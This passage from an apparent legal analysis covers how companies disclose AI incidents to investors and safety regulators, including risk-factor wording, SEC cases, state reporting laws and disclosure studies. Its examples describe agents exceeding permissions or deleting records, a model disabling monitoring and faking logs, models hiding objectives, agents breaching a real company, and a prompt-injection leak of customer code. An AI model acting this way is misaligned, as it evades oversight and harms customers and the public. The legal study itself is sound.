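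5. **Is a public statement now wrong?** The team checks launch dates, test scores, safety claims and risk ratings, as well as anything the company is about to publish.

The team records a finding and closes it if the possible cost is small and no statement is wrong. It sends a finding to the committee if the cost could be material or an important statement may be false. When a potentially costly finding is still unclear, the team should set a date to look at it again and tell the company's lawyers, who can stop insiders from trading.

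The example company's new coding agent exceeded its permissions in three of 400 runs. The agent is unreleased, but the company expects it to bring in $1.2 billion in its first year. If engineers fix the fault in two days and it does not recur in several thousand further runs, the team can close the matter. If they need six months to retrain the agent, the company could lose $600 million of revenue, which would cut its pre-tax income by up to 7.5% if costs stayed the same, so the committee should meet. The committee should also meet if the chief executive has just told investors that the agent "never exceeds its permissions", even if the repair would be quick.

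For a near-miss, the committee should also ask what prevented the harm. Suppose the company's agent tries to delete a hospital's patient records, which would have cost the company $3 billion. If an automatic safeguard blocked the command as planned, the event is partly evidence that the safeguard works. If an engineer happened to be watching and stopped it, the company was lucky, and a similar command may succeed next time. The committee might then raise its estimate of the chance of such a loss from 0.5% to 10%. That would raise the expected loss from $15 million to $300 million, or 3.75% of annual pre-tax income, even though the company hasn't lost anything yet.

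### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

Disclosure duties might lead developers to test less, or to avoid writing down what they find. A company that does not look for faults has fewer to disclose, and written test results can help plaintiffs prove that executives knew about a danger. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about safety laws. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, it has a reason to do them badly or not at all. They add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

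Developers still have reasons to test their models, even if they may have to disclose what they find. Under *Omnicare*, a developer that calls its model safe without the investigation investors would expect can be liable for not disclosing that. Matrixx's lack of studies likewise did not protect it when it vouched for its ingredient's safety. Most findings are immaterial, and *Sanofi* lets companies leave out many facts that weigh against their opinions. Testing also makes commercial sense, since a fault that reaches customers can cost far more than one found in the laboratory.

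Kagan rejected the related worry that companies would stop giving useful opinions. She saw no sign that liability for misleading facts had silenced companies, and said sellers have strong reasons to talk about what they sell. But her argument was about documents used to sell securities. A developer doesn't have to publish a detailed safety report to sell shares, and could replace it with a few vague sentences that no investor could challenge.

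The reply therefore works best for developers that want to make specific safety claims, because they need tests to support them, but it does little about a company that prefers to say nothing. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments and periodic reports to government. The reports could be anonymous and combined with those of other companies. A developer would then have to test even if it didn't plan to discuss the results, and would have less reason to fear being singled out for finding a fault.

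## Wording a risk that has already happened

Risk factors often warn that something "could" happen when it already has. Companies copy most of their risk factors from one filing to the next, so a warning that was accurate in February can become a half-truth by May. Two Ninth Circuit decisions, both involving data leaks at technology companies, set the strictest rule on such warnings.

### The flaw in Google+

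In the spring of 2018, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers for about three years. According to investors who later sued, Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would immediately attract regulators and draw comparisons with Facebook, then in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The investors alleged that executives decided to keep quiet.

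Alphabet had warned in its latest annual report that privacy concerns, "even if unfounded, could damage our reputation". In its next two quarterly reports, it said that its risk factors had not materially changed. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investors had plausibly alleged that the quarterly reports were misleading, because Alphabet warned of what "could" happen when it knew that the risk had already happened.

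Google had already fixed the flaw and said it had found no evidence that any developer misused the data, so the event resembled a near-miss. But the court said the fix did not remove the danger to a business that depends on users' trust. The memo also hurt Alphabet's defence because it suggested that executives understood how important the news was. A memo recommending silence about an AI agent's escape from a test could be just as damaging to a developer. Alphabet settled the suit for $350 million in 2024, before any court had decided whether the allegations were true.

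### Facebook's warning about misused data

The Guardian first reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had Facebook users' data, and Facebook said it was investigating. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook soon concluded that the transfer had broken its policies and told Cambridge Analytica to delete the data, but did not publish these findings. In February 2017, Facebook warned in its annual report that "improper access to or disclosure of our data or user data" could harm its reputation and business.

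In *In re Facebook* (2023), a divided Ninth Circuit panel let investors sue over this warning. The majority held that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how much the misuse would hurt the company. Judge Bumatay, dissenting, read the warning as referring to damage to Facebook's business, and said the investors had not sufficiently alleged that Facebook knew of any such damage when it filed the report.

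Facebook had admitted in the same passage that hacking and malware "have occurred on our systems in the past". The Department of Justice argued that this made the warning more misleading. An investor who reads that hacking has happened and that misuse of data could happen will naturally assume that the misuse has not. An AI developer would invite the same mistake if it admitted that users had tricked its chatbot but wrote that its agents "could" act without permission, when they already had.

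The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024, after oral argument, without ruling on the question. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore still binds federal trial courts in California, where Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### The argument that risk factors only look forward

Facebook's *Brief for the Petitioners* argues that a risk is by definition something that may happen in the future, and that investors understand "could" and "may" in that sense. Other SEC rules, such as Item 103 on lawsuits, ask about past or present events, but Item 105 on risk factors does not mention them. The brief gives the example of Costco, which warned in 2023 that hurricanes and pandemics may delay its deliveries. No sensible investor took this to mean that such events had never disrupted its business. An investor might even infer the opposite,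 since a company has more reason to warn of something it has experienced.

Facebook also relied on *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Yum, a fast-food company, had warned that food safety problems could hurt its profits. Investors alleged that Yum already knew eight batches of its chicken in China had tested positive for drug and antibiotic residues. The court called risk factors "inherently prospective" and thought a reasonable investor would be unlikely to infer anything from them about a company's current safety.

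The Ninth Circuit's rule could also lead companies to disclose too much. Facebook argued that, to avoid lawsuits, companies would list every past instance of every risk, and investors would have to search through the list for anything useful. Mentioning a trivial event could itself mislead investors by making the event look important. The trade association SIFMA also opposed the rule.

Facebook also complained about hindsight. Its share price did not fall when the press reported the misuse in 2015, and nobody sued over the identical warning in its next annual report. Investors sued only after the price fell in 2018. Such suits are expensive even for a company that might win. Of the 190 securities cases that ended in 2023, 90 settled, for a total of $3.9 billion. Facebook added that not mentioning the risk at all would have been safer under Rule 10b-5.

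### The reply from investors and the government

The Department of Justice, which supported the investors, compared the warning to an estate agent telling a buyer that a rise in crime could reduce a house's value, when burglars have just broken into several homes in the street. The agent has misled the buyer. But someone who says that rain would cancel next month's concert does not imply that yesterday was dry, so whether a warning implies that something has not happened depends on the context. On this view, Costco's warning is harmless because everyone knows that hurricanes and pandemics happen.

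The department said the Sixth Circuit gave no reasoning in *Bondali* for its view of what investors infer. The court did not publish the decision as binding precedent, and it suggested that eight batches were too minor to matter to a company of Yum's size. That suggestion fits the Ninth Circuit's approach, under which investors can sue over an omitted event only if it was material.

The investors accepted that an old event with no continuing effect on the business would not make a warning materially misleading. That point was close to the question the Supreme Court had agreed to decide, so the concession may be why the Court dropped the case, though it gave no reason.

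The department also answered the complaint about hindsight. It argued that the 2015 article had not told investors the full story, and that Facebook made the problem look less serious by responding that it was still investigating. The SEC can still penalise a company whose silence breaches Item 105, and buyers in a public offering can sue under Section 11.

For a serious incident, the investors and the government have the better argument, since a company can usually avoid misleading investors by adding a sentence or two. Facebook's objection is more persuasive for small events that happen constantly. Users get around chatbots' safeguards every day, and investors don't want a list of every instance. A developer can say that this happens regularly and has not yet had a material effect, provided someone has checked that this is true.

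### One leak under three rules

Some courts take a middle position and treat a warning as misleading only if the company knows that the past event is almost certain to harm its business. Facebook attributed this rule to the First, Second and Tenth Circuits. But the Department of Justice cited the same First Circuit decision, *Karth v. Keryx*, in support of the investors, so the law is less settled than Facebook's account suggests.

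Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a file that make the example company's coding assistant send customers' confidential code to outsiders. The affected customers pay $600 million a year, and the disclosure committee thinks there is a 30% chance they will all leave. Losing them could reduce annual pre-tax income by up to 7.5%. The company's next report warns only that its AI products "could" expose customers' data and harm its business.

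| Rule | Is the warning misleading? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors look forward (*Bondali*) | Probably not | The warning describes only the future |
| The harm must be almost certain | Probably not | A 30% chance is far from certain |
| The event has already happened (*Alphabet* and *Facebook*) | Probably yes, if the leak is material | Investors would assume there had been no such leak |

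A company should word its risk factors to satisfy the Ninth Circuit's rule, because it cannot be sure where investors will sue. An accurate account of the leak would also satisfy the other two rules.

### The SEC's settlements

The SEC has brought its own cases against companies on the same theory. In three of them, the companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings or allegations.

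| Company | Penalty | What it presented as only a possibility | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altaba, formerly Yahoo (2018) | $35 million | Data breaches and the damage they might cause | Hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts in 2014 |
| Facebook (2019) | $100 million | Misuse of users' data by developers | Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users |
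| Pearson, an educational publisher (2021) | $1 million | A data privacy incident | Hackers had stolen millions of student records in 2018 |

Yahoo's security team learned of the breach within days, but the company did not tell the public until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Verizon then negotiated the price down by $350 million, which is unusually direct evidence that the breach mattered to a buyer.

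Pearson used hypothetical wording in a press statement as well as in its filing. In the statement, it said the stolen data "may include" dates of birth and email addresses, although it knew the hackers had taken them. "May" is accurate only while a company does not know. After an AI incident, the committee should therefore ask investigators which facts they have confirmed since the last draft.

The settlements show how the SEC interprets risk factors, but they do not bind courts. The penalties are also a poor guide to what a misleading warning costs. Facebook's penalty was about 0.4% of its 2018 pre-tax income, while Alphabet paid its investors three and a half times the dollar amount of that penalty over a flaw that nobody was known to have exploited.

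### How Meta and Anthropic describe AI risks

Meta, formerly Facebook, warns in its January 2026 Form 10-K about errors by AI agents and about prompt injection, the kind of attack that caused the example company's leak. Both warnings are more specific than a general statement that AI may not work as intended. Under the ruling against Meta, however, presenting such an attack as only a possibility could be misleading if the company has already suffered a serious one. Meta therefore has to check these warnings against its incident records each time it files.

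Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's first chance to describe its risks to public investors, reports in several places what has already happened. The company says its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also says that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Investors who read these passages cannot conclude that the safeguards have always held or that the dangerous abilities are still to come.

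Other passages describe only what could happen. Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". On its own, this warning might suggest that Anthropic's models had never acted harmfully without instructions, but the company also names incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems or sent the police a false tip. ABC News reports that, according to Philadelphia police, a model submitted the tip in a homicide investigation. Naming the incidents makes the general warning much harder to attack as a half-truth, although a plaintiff could still argue that Anthropic left out how serious they were or why they happened. SpaceX's warning about lost markets is open to a similar objection because it did not name the markets.

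Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out two related warnings that investors could use more directly. First, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". This affects how far investors can trust the company's later safety claims. Second, it says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe, which suggests that shareholders could bear a loss that insurance would normally cover.

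### Whether such length informs or buries

Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, which would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares them with those in other technology companies' IPO filings. The next longest in the comparison, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, has 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600.

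Companies have legal reasons to write filings this long. Buyers in an IPO can sue under Section 11 over an omission, but not over too many warnings. The statutory safe harbour also doesn't cover predictions in an IPO, so a company needs specific warnings to be protected by the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. These incentives existed long before the Ninth Circuit's rulings, so the length of Anthropic's filing is weak evidence for Facebook's claim that those rulings would make filings longer.

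Readers disagree about what the length achieves. Nolan calls the warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down the danger, and complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He describes such filings in general as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though with some parts that matter. Anthropic's main sentence on the subject begins "Concerns have been raised", so investors learn that somebody is worried but not what the company believes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more definite in public. Nolan reports that he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

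A long document can still give investors useful information. Analysts can search it, and they have strong reasons to find a sentence that affects the share price. Other investors benefit because the price then reflects what the analysts learned. The SEC also requires a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors run past 15 pages, and that summary matters more than the other ninety or so pages to most people who buy a few shares.

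But a company cannot protect itself simply by mentioning a fact somewhere. Under the buried-facts doctrine, a court can find a document misleading if it scatters or hides important information so that a reasonable investor would miss its significance. If the example company described its leak only on page 80, between warnings about office leases and exchange rates, and told investors in the summary that its assistant "could" expose data, investors could argue that it had buried the leak. The company should describe the leak next to the warning about data exposure, which is incomplete without it, and mention the leak in the summary if it is among the main risks.

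Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty concerns how they run the company and does not extend Item 105 to harms that fall only on the public.

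### Rewriting one risk factor

Suppose the example company has used this risk factor for years:

> Our AI products may contain errors or be misused, which could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business.

Almost any software company could print the same sentence, and it gives investors no idea of which product might fail or how much that would matter. Before the leak, the company could have written this instead:

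> Our coding assistant, which supplies about 10% of our revenue, reads customers' confidential code. An attacker could hide instructions in a file and make the assistant send that code to outsiders. In our tests, our filters stop most of these attacks but not all. If an attack succeeded, customers could cancel their contracts or sue us.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Names the product and its share of revenue | Investors can judge how large the damage could be, and the SEC discourages generic risks |
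| Describes a particular attack | Investors learn how the harm would happen |
| Says that the filters do not stop every attack | The company already knows this from its tests, so "our filters could fail" would present a known fact as a possibility |
| Keeps "could" for the attack and the cancellations | No serious attack has yet succeeded |

Suppose the leak happens in February 2027. In its next quarterly report, the company should replace the passage:

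> In February 2027, an attacker hid instructions in a file and made our coding assistant send customers' confidential code to outsiders. The affected customers paid us about $600 million in 2026. By 31 March, those who had paid $150 million of that had cancelled their contracts, and others may follow. We have strengthened our filters, but some similar attacks still succeed in our tests. A regulator is investigating the leak and could fine us or restrict the product. Further attacks could cause more customers to leave.

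| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Could hide" becomes "hid", with a date | The attack has happened |
| Gives the revenue from the affected customers | Investors can estimate the largest direct loss of business from this leak |
| Reports the cancellations | The harm to the business has begun, so a warning that customers "could cancel" would repeat the original fault |
| Mentions the remaining weakness next to the repair | Reporting only the repair would suggest that the company had solved the problem |
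| Keeps "may" and "could" for further cancellations, fines and attacks | Nobody knows yet whether these will happen |
| Leaves out the exact instructions that the attacker used | Investors do not need them, and other attackers could copy them |

The company also has to change the passage's heading. Item 105 requires a heading for each risk, and the investors in *Facebook* challenged the heading as well as the text. An accurate heading would be "An attack on our coding assistant has exposed customers' code, and further attacks could harm our business." If the heading were only "Attacks on our AI products could harm our business," the line investors are most likely to read would still describe the attack as only a possibility.

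If the leak had exposed ten lines of code from one small customer, the company would not need to describe it separately. It could write that attackers occasionally succeed and that no attack has had a material effect so far. But it could no longer write "if an attack succeeded", because some readers would take this to mean that none had.

The new passage also has to agree with everything else the company publishes about the leak. Because the leak is a cybersecurity incident, the company has already described it in a Form 8-K if it decided in March that the leak was material. If the company reported in the 8-K that 200 customers lost code and engineers later find that the number was 350, it should correct the 8-K rather than leave investors to find the difference in the quarterly report. In later reports, the company should update the number of cancellations and keep describing the leak for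 as long as it affects how a reasonable investor would understand the warning.

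## Checking investor statements against reports to safety regulators

A company's statements to investors about an AI incident have to agree with its reports to safety regulators, who may hear about the incident first and in confidence. California has required such reports since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require them from 1 January 2027. These laws are meant to protect the public from disasters, so they cover some incidents that are immaterial to investors and miss others that are material. A confidential report can become evidence that executives knew something they did not tell investors.

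### What developers must report, and how quickly

The three state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition of a critical safety incident is the same in California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. It covers four events:

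1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.
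3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires incident reports for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed a federal reporting rule in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

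| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No access through public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York (from 1 January 2027) | Same | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, with summaries from 2028 |
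| SB 315, Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Same | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Same, with the first summary due by 2029 |
| Article 73, EU AI Act (in practice from December 2027) | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | At most 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, and 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach | A national authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | No general publication; authorities must protect confidential information |
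| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Dangerous behaviour or abilities, theft of weights, or serious harm averted only by luck | 7 days after knowing or reasonably believing that it occurred | Secretary of Commerce | No access through public-records requests |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

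The state deadlines depend on what the company knows about the danger, whereas the Item 1.05 deadline for a cybersecurity incident starts only when the company decides that the incident is material. Suppose the example company learns on a Friday evening that it lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by Monday evening, quite possibly before its disclosure committee has met.

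In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The amended timetable in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not postpone Article 73 by name, but it postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to until those dates.

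A different EU duty affects frontier developers sooner. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and according to the National Law Review, the EU kept the reporting duties for these models on their original timetable. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows up to five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

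### Incidents that fall under only one set of rules

Under each of the state laws, a fall in the value of a company's shares, the loss that matters most to shareholders, does not count as property damage. If a model failure halved the example company's $200 billion market value, none of that $100 billion loss would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

| Incident at the example company | Report to the states? | Material to investors? |
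|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights of its best-selling model, and nobody is hurt | No | Probably yes |
| A coding model gets worse, and customers who pay $4 billion a year start to leave | No | Very probably yes |
| It loses control of a warehouse model, which breaks one worker's wrist | Yes | Probably no, if the fault is easy to repair |
| A model hides its actions from the company's monitors during ordinary work, in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk | Yes | Depends on whether the company can fix the model, and how much it earns |

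The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have been material for a listed developer that earned most of its income from the models involved. But Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, doubt that any state law would require the developer to report it. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm on a larger scale than this breach caused.

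That leaves deception, and they find some doubt about each part of the definition. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may only have used every available means to complete their task, and it was not publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking skills but apparently not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. The hardest part to satisfy is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far less serious than mass injury or $1 billion of damage.

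A developer could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report, but this is open to argument, because an unreleased model had just carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the routes to catastrophe that the laws name. Arnold and Llerena object that the laws get the order backwards, since a regulator often needs a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous.

Moran's bill would probably have covered the breach. It applies to attempts by a model to circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody is hurt. It exempts behaviour that arises solely because a test was designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's agents went well beyond their test.

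The bill also covers serious harm that was reasonably likely but was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. Its examples of such circumstances are a third party's actions and a user's lack of ability or intent to cause harm. Suppose the example company's agent starts deleting patient records at a hundred hospitals, and a technician at one of them happens to notice and warns the others in time. The company might have to report this because its own controls didn't stop the deletions, and it would then be stating in writing that only luck had prevented the harm.

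### What a safety report proves about materiality

A report to a safety regulator does not by itself make an incident material. The state laws do not mention what a reasonable investor would want to know, and each provides that its duties add to those under other laws. A company that has reported the warehouse injury can still decide that investors do not need to hear about it. A company may also have to tell investors about the theft of a model's weights even if it has no duty to report the theft to a state.

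When a developer uses the wording of the safety laws to report that a model's deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", "materially" refers to danger to the public. A plaintiff may quote the phrase as if the company had admitted that the incident was material to investors. The disclosure committee should separately record its decision on whether the incident is material to investors, with reasons based on revenue, customers and likely government action.

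A report can still be useful evidence. It gives the date of the incident and shows that the company knew about it by the filing date, which helps to prove scienter. The company must also state why the incident qualifies for reporting, so it cannot easily claim later that it considered the incident trivial. If the report leads a regulator to investigate or restrict the model, the possible cost to the company rises. An incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property will usually be material anyway, because of the lawsuits and restrictions that follow.

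Early reports may also be wrong, since a developer may have only 72 hours to write one. The state laws let the developer file an amended report when it learns more. The developer should keep both versions to show a court what it believed at each date. The safety team should send the committee each report when filing it, and tell the committee about any amendment.

### The dual misrepresentation argument

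Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, argue in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that the records these laws require will make it easier to challenge what companies tell investors. They use "dual misrepresentation" for the risk that one inconsistency leads to liability under both an AI law and securities or consumer law. They accept that the legal theory is old, but say developers must now write down much more detailed material, including summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that large developers normally send to state agencies every three months.

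A company's statements to investors can differ from its safety reports in scope or terminology. For example, its published safety report may describe an incident-reporting process for a single family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the process covers "all" its AI systems. The company may also use a technical term loosely on an earnings call, although a statute or industry standard defines it precisely.

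The main example is the investors' suit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account emerged only after California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. The suit also challenged claims about "Level 4 autonomy". In March 2025 the judge compared the regulatory record with the public statements and found the gaps sufficient for the investors to allege both falsity and scienter.

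The example supports the argument, but it also shows that a company's statements to investors and regulators can be consistent and still mislead, because both can omit the same fact. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to federal safety regulators, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

AI safety reports may also be harder for investors to use than the record in the Cruise case, because the state laws keep them confidential. Investors who sue a company can seek its documents, but federal law normally makes them wait until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. To rely on a report before then, they need to learn about it some other way, such as through a leak or a regulator's public action. The SEC can get the reports much more easily, because it can demand documents during an investigation. California and Illinois may also pass incident reports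 to the federal government.

If only a state agency received the report, investors cannot have known about it, so the company also cannot use the truth-on-the-market defence.

Moran's bill would weaken the dual misrepresentation argument when it relies on federal reports. Courts could not admit a report, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer that filed it, and plaintiffs could not obtain these documents in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could still use independently obtained evidence, such as the engineers' original logs. The state laws do not protect reports in this way.

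### An earnings call one week after a report

Suppose the example company discovers on 13 April 2027 that one of its models switched off a monitoring tool during ordinary work and wrote false log entries to hide this. The company concludes that this is a critical safety incident and reports it to all three states on 15 April. On an earnings call on 22 April, an analyst asks about safety, and the chief executive answers, "Our safeguards are effective."

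The report does not automatically make that answer false, since "effective" does not mean perfect. A judge might also call the answer puffery, but the analyst's question makes it more specific, and *Omnicare* requires an opinion to fairly match what the speaker knows. The answer is probably a half-truth if the model evaded the monitors for three weeks and engineers found out by accident. If a second safeguard caught the model within a minute, the report supports the chief executive's answer.

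| Possible answer on the call | Comparison with the report |
|---|---|
| "We take safety very seriously" | No contradiction, because the answer is too vague to test |
| "Our filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests in testing" | No direct contradiction, because the filters deal with users' requests and the report concerns the model's own behaviour |
| "Our monitoring has caught every attempt to evade it" | Direct contradiction, if the monitoring missed this one |
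| "We recently found that a model had evaded our monitoring, and we have not yet fixed the cause" | Consistent, if the report describes the same event and the cause is still unrepaired |

A contradiction alone does not prove fraud. The incident must also be material, which is likely if the model brings in a large share of revenue and the repair will take months, but unlikely if the model is a small internal experiment. Investors must also show scienter. The report proves that somebody at the company knew about the incident, but not that the chief executive had read the report. A briefing note prepared for the call would be better evidence of what the chief executive knew.

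The same sentence could also breach the safety laws, each of which forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A breach does not require a sale of shares or an intent to deceive. Good faith is a defence only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless answer could break a state law without being securities fraud. Only the state attorneys general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation in each state. Three such fines would total less than 0.04% of the example company's annual pre-tax income, so a shareholder suit would be the greater financial threat.

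Pao and colleagues recommend that the staff responsible for safety reports, securities filings and publicity review statements about AI together and check words such as "all" and "fully". Before the call, someone who had read the 15 April report should have reviewed the chief executive's prepared answers. The chief executive could also have declined to discuss safeguards. Reporting an incident to a state does not create a duty to mention it to investors.

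### The EU's rule for listed companies

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation makes silence much harder to justify, because a listed company must publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to affect the share price significantly if published. The last condition depends on whether a reasonable investor would be likely to use the information in an investment decision, so it resembles the American materiality test. The rule covers companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities in the EU. It normally doesn't apply to an American developer listed only on Nasdaq, but a company listed in both Frankfurt and New York must follow both EU and American rules.

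If the example company were listed in Frankfurt and started losing $500 million of business because its model gave bad answers, it would have to publish the news promptly, provided it was likely to move the share price significantly. If the company were listed in the United States, investors might have to wait for the next quarterly report.

The EU also treats unlikely disasters differently. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), a case about the departure of the carmaker's chief executive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a future event counts as precise information only if there is a realistic prospect that it will happen. The court refused to lower that requirement for events with a large effect on the share price, whereas under the American test a greater magnitude can make up for a lower probability. A 2% chance of losing $20 billion might therefore be material under *Basic* without the disaster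 itself being inside information in the EU. The difference is smaller in practice, because a test result revealing the danger is an existing fact and can itself be inside information.

Since 5 June 2026, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, only the final event. A developer that spends two months deciding whether to abandon a model could probably wait until it has decided before publishing anything, if it keeps the matter confidential. The steps can still be inside information, so insiders must not trade on them. A break-in that has already happened is harder to present as a step in a process, even if the investigation continues for months.

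A company can also delay publishing other inside information if immediate publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information secret, and the information does not conflict with its latest public communication on the same subject. New rules introduced the third condition in June, replacing a less specific requirement that the delay not be likely to mislead the public. Suppose the chief executive's answer on 22 April was accurate, but engineers discover in May that the safeguards do not work. If the discovery is price-sensitive, a company under the EU rule cannot delay the news, because it contradicts what the company last told investors. In the United States, the company would face only the disputed duty to update.

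## Comparing the standard with what companies have disclosed

Companies almost never tell US investors about specific AI incidents. Two groups of researchers found this in autumn 2026 by comparing public records of incidents with SEC filings. Neither group could determine how many of the incidents were material, but their results help in judging proposals to change the rules.

### Following 307 incidents into company filings

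Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started with the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 or later in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They removed those they could not link to an American listed company, such as incidents at private developers, which left 307 incidents at 21 companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of these. They then searched each company's Forms 8-K, 10-K and 10-Q for the 12 months after each incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

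| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, without a clear account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. If a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, for example, a warning that chatbots may give wrong answers would match only the technology.

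Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows involved a large cost or a legal case. Zillow, the property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Three of the incidents were at General Motors, including one linked to a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise. The others were legal matters at Meta and Tesla. None of the 57 errors by generative AI, the category that includes most chatbot failures, led to a specific disclosure, nor did any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content.

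The count of seven specific disclosures is an upper bound, and it falls to five if two disputed incidents are classified differently. A second person independently coded 68 of the incidents and agreed with the first coding in 85% of cases, but disagreed about all three incidents in the second row. The researchers then reviewed those three, moved one to the first row, and left the other two in place.

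The search could also have missed some disclosures. To check, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the last two rows and found no overlooked disclosure. Because the sample was small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. At that rate, the search would have missed about 21 disclosures across all 300 incidents in those rows, three times as many as it found. Even then, companies would have disclosed fewer than one incident in ten.

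### Whether companies had warned of that kind of harm

A company can warn investors about a type of harm before an incident happens. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had done so. They combined three incident databases and found 1,901 incidents at companies that had filed reports with the SEC both before and after each incident. They sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and looked for the same type in the companies' risk factors.

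| Before the incident | Next filing | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned of this type of risk | Still disclosed it | 845 | 44.5% |
| No warning | Disclosed it | 99 | 5.2% |
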